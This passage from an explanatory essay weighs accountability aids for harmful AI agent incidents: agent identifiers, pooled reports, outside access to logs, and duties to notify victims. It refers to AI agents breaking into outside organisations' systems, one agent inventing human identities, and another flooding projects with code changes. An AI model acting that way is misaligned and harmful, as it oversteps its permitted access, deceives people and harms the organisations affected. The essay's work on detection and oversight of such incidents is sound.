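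An agent identifier would be a label on an agent's messages and requests that lets an outsider find out who is responsible for the agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, and by then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. With a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it spotted the intrusion, and Shambaugh could have contacted the operator or an intermediary that knew who the operator was.

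But the agents that cause trouble may lack a genuine identifier. An agent that invents human identities could also invent a label, so a website or network would have to verify the label. A label that named only the model would not have identified Rathbun's operator, who used several models. Anthropic did not know that its test agents could reach the internet, so it had no obvious reason to label their traffic for outsiders.

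Identifiers also threaten people's privacy. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A registry could reduce the risk by passing complaints to the operator and disclosing the operator's name only to a court or regulator.

Pooling reports works best when each person has noticed something minor. The maintainers of 95 projects might each have seen one or two code changes from Kai Gritun and thought nothing of them, but their combined records would have shown a new account submitting more than seven a day. OpenAI and Hugging Face pooled their findings in a similar way when they compared the credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. A standing channel could also record such reports without waiting for a journalist. But the victims in the Anthropic case could not have pooled reports,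 because they had noticed nothing.

Of these aids, only access to logs directly helps detect harms that nobody outside has noticed. It could also lead to more disclosure if outside investigators were free to publish their findings. Even preparing for an outside review can expose failures, as when Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information with them.

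Most outsiders get far less information. Anthropic published the transcript of the malicious package incident but said in July that it could not yet release others because it needed to protect the affected organisations. Casar objected that, without the logs, outsiders could not check Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-ins. Letting independent investigators examine the records confidentially would resolve part of this conflict.

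But no investigator could read all the logs. Anthropic's wider search used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Outsiders would need similar tools, which might miss the same problems as the developer's. They could reduce this risk by using another company's model, reading a random sample themselves, and checking the logs against evidence from the people affected.

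None of these aids would broaden what the AI Incident Database counts as an incident, so it would normally still exclude a statistical finding from the logs.

Reviewers also have to tell the victims what they find. A right to request one's own records helps only people who already suspect something, and the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into did not know there was anything to request. A duty to notify them would have helped more, provided it came with a duty to look for such break-ins.
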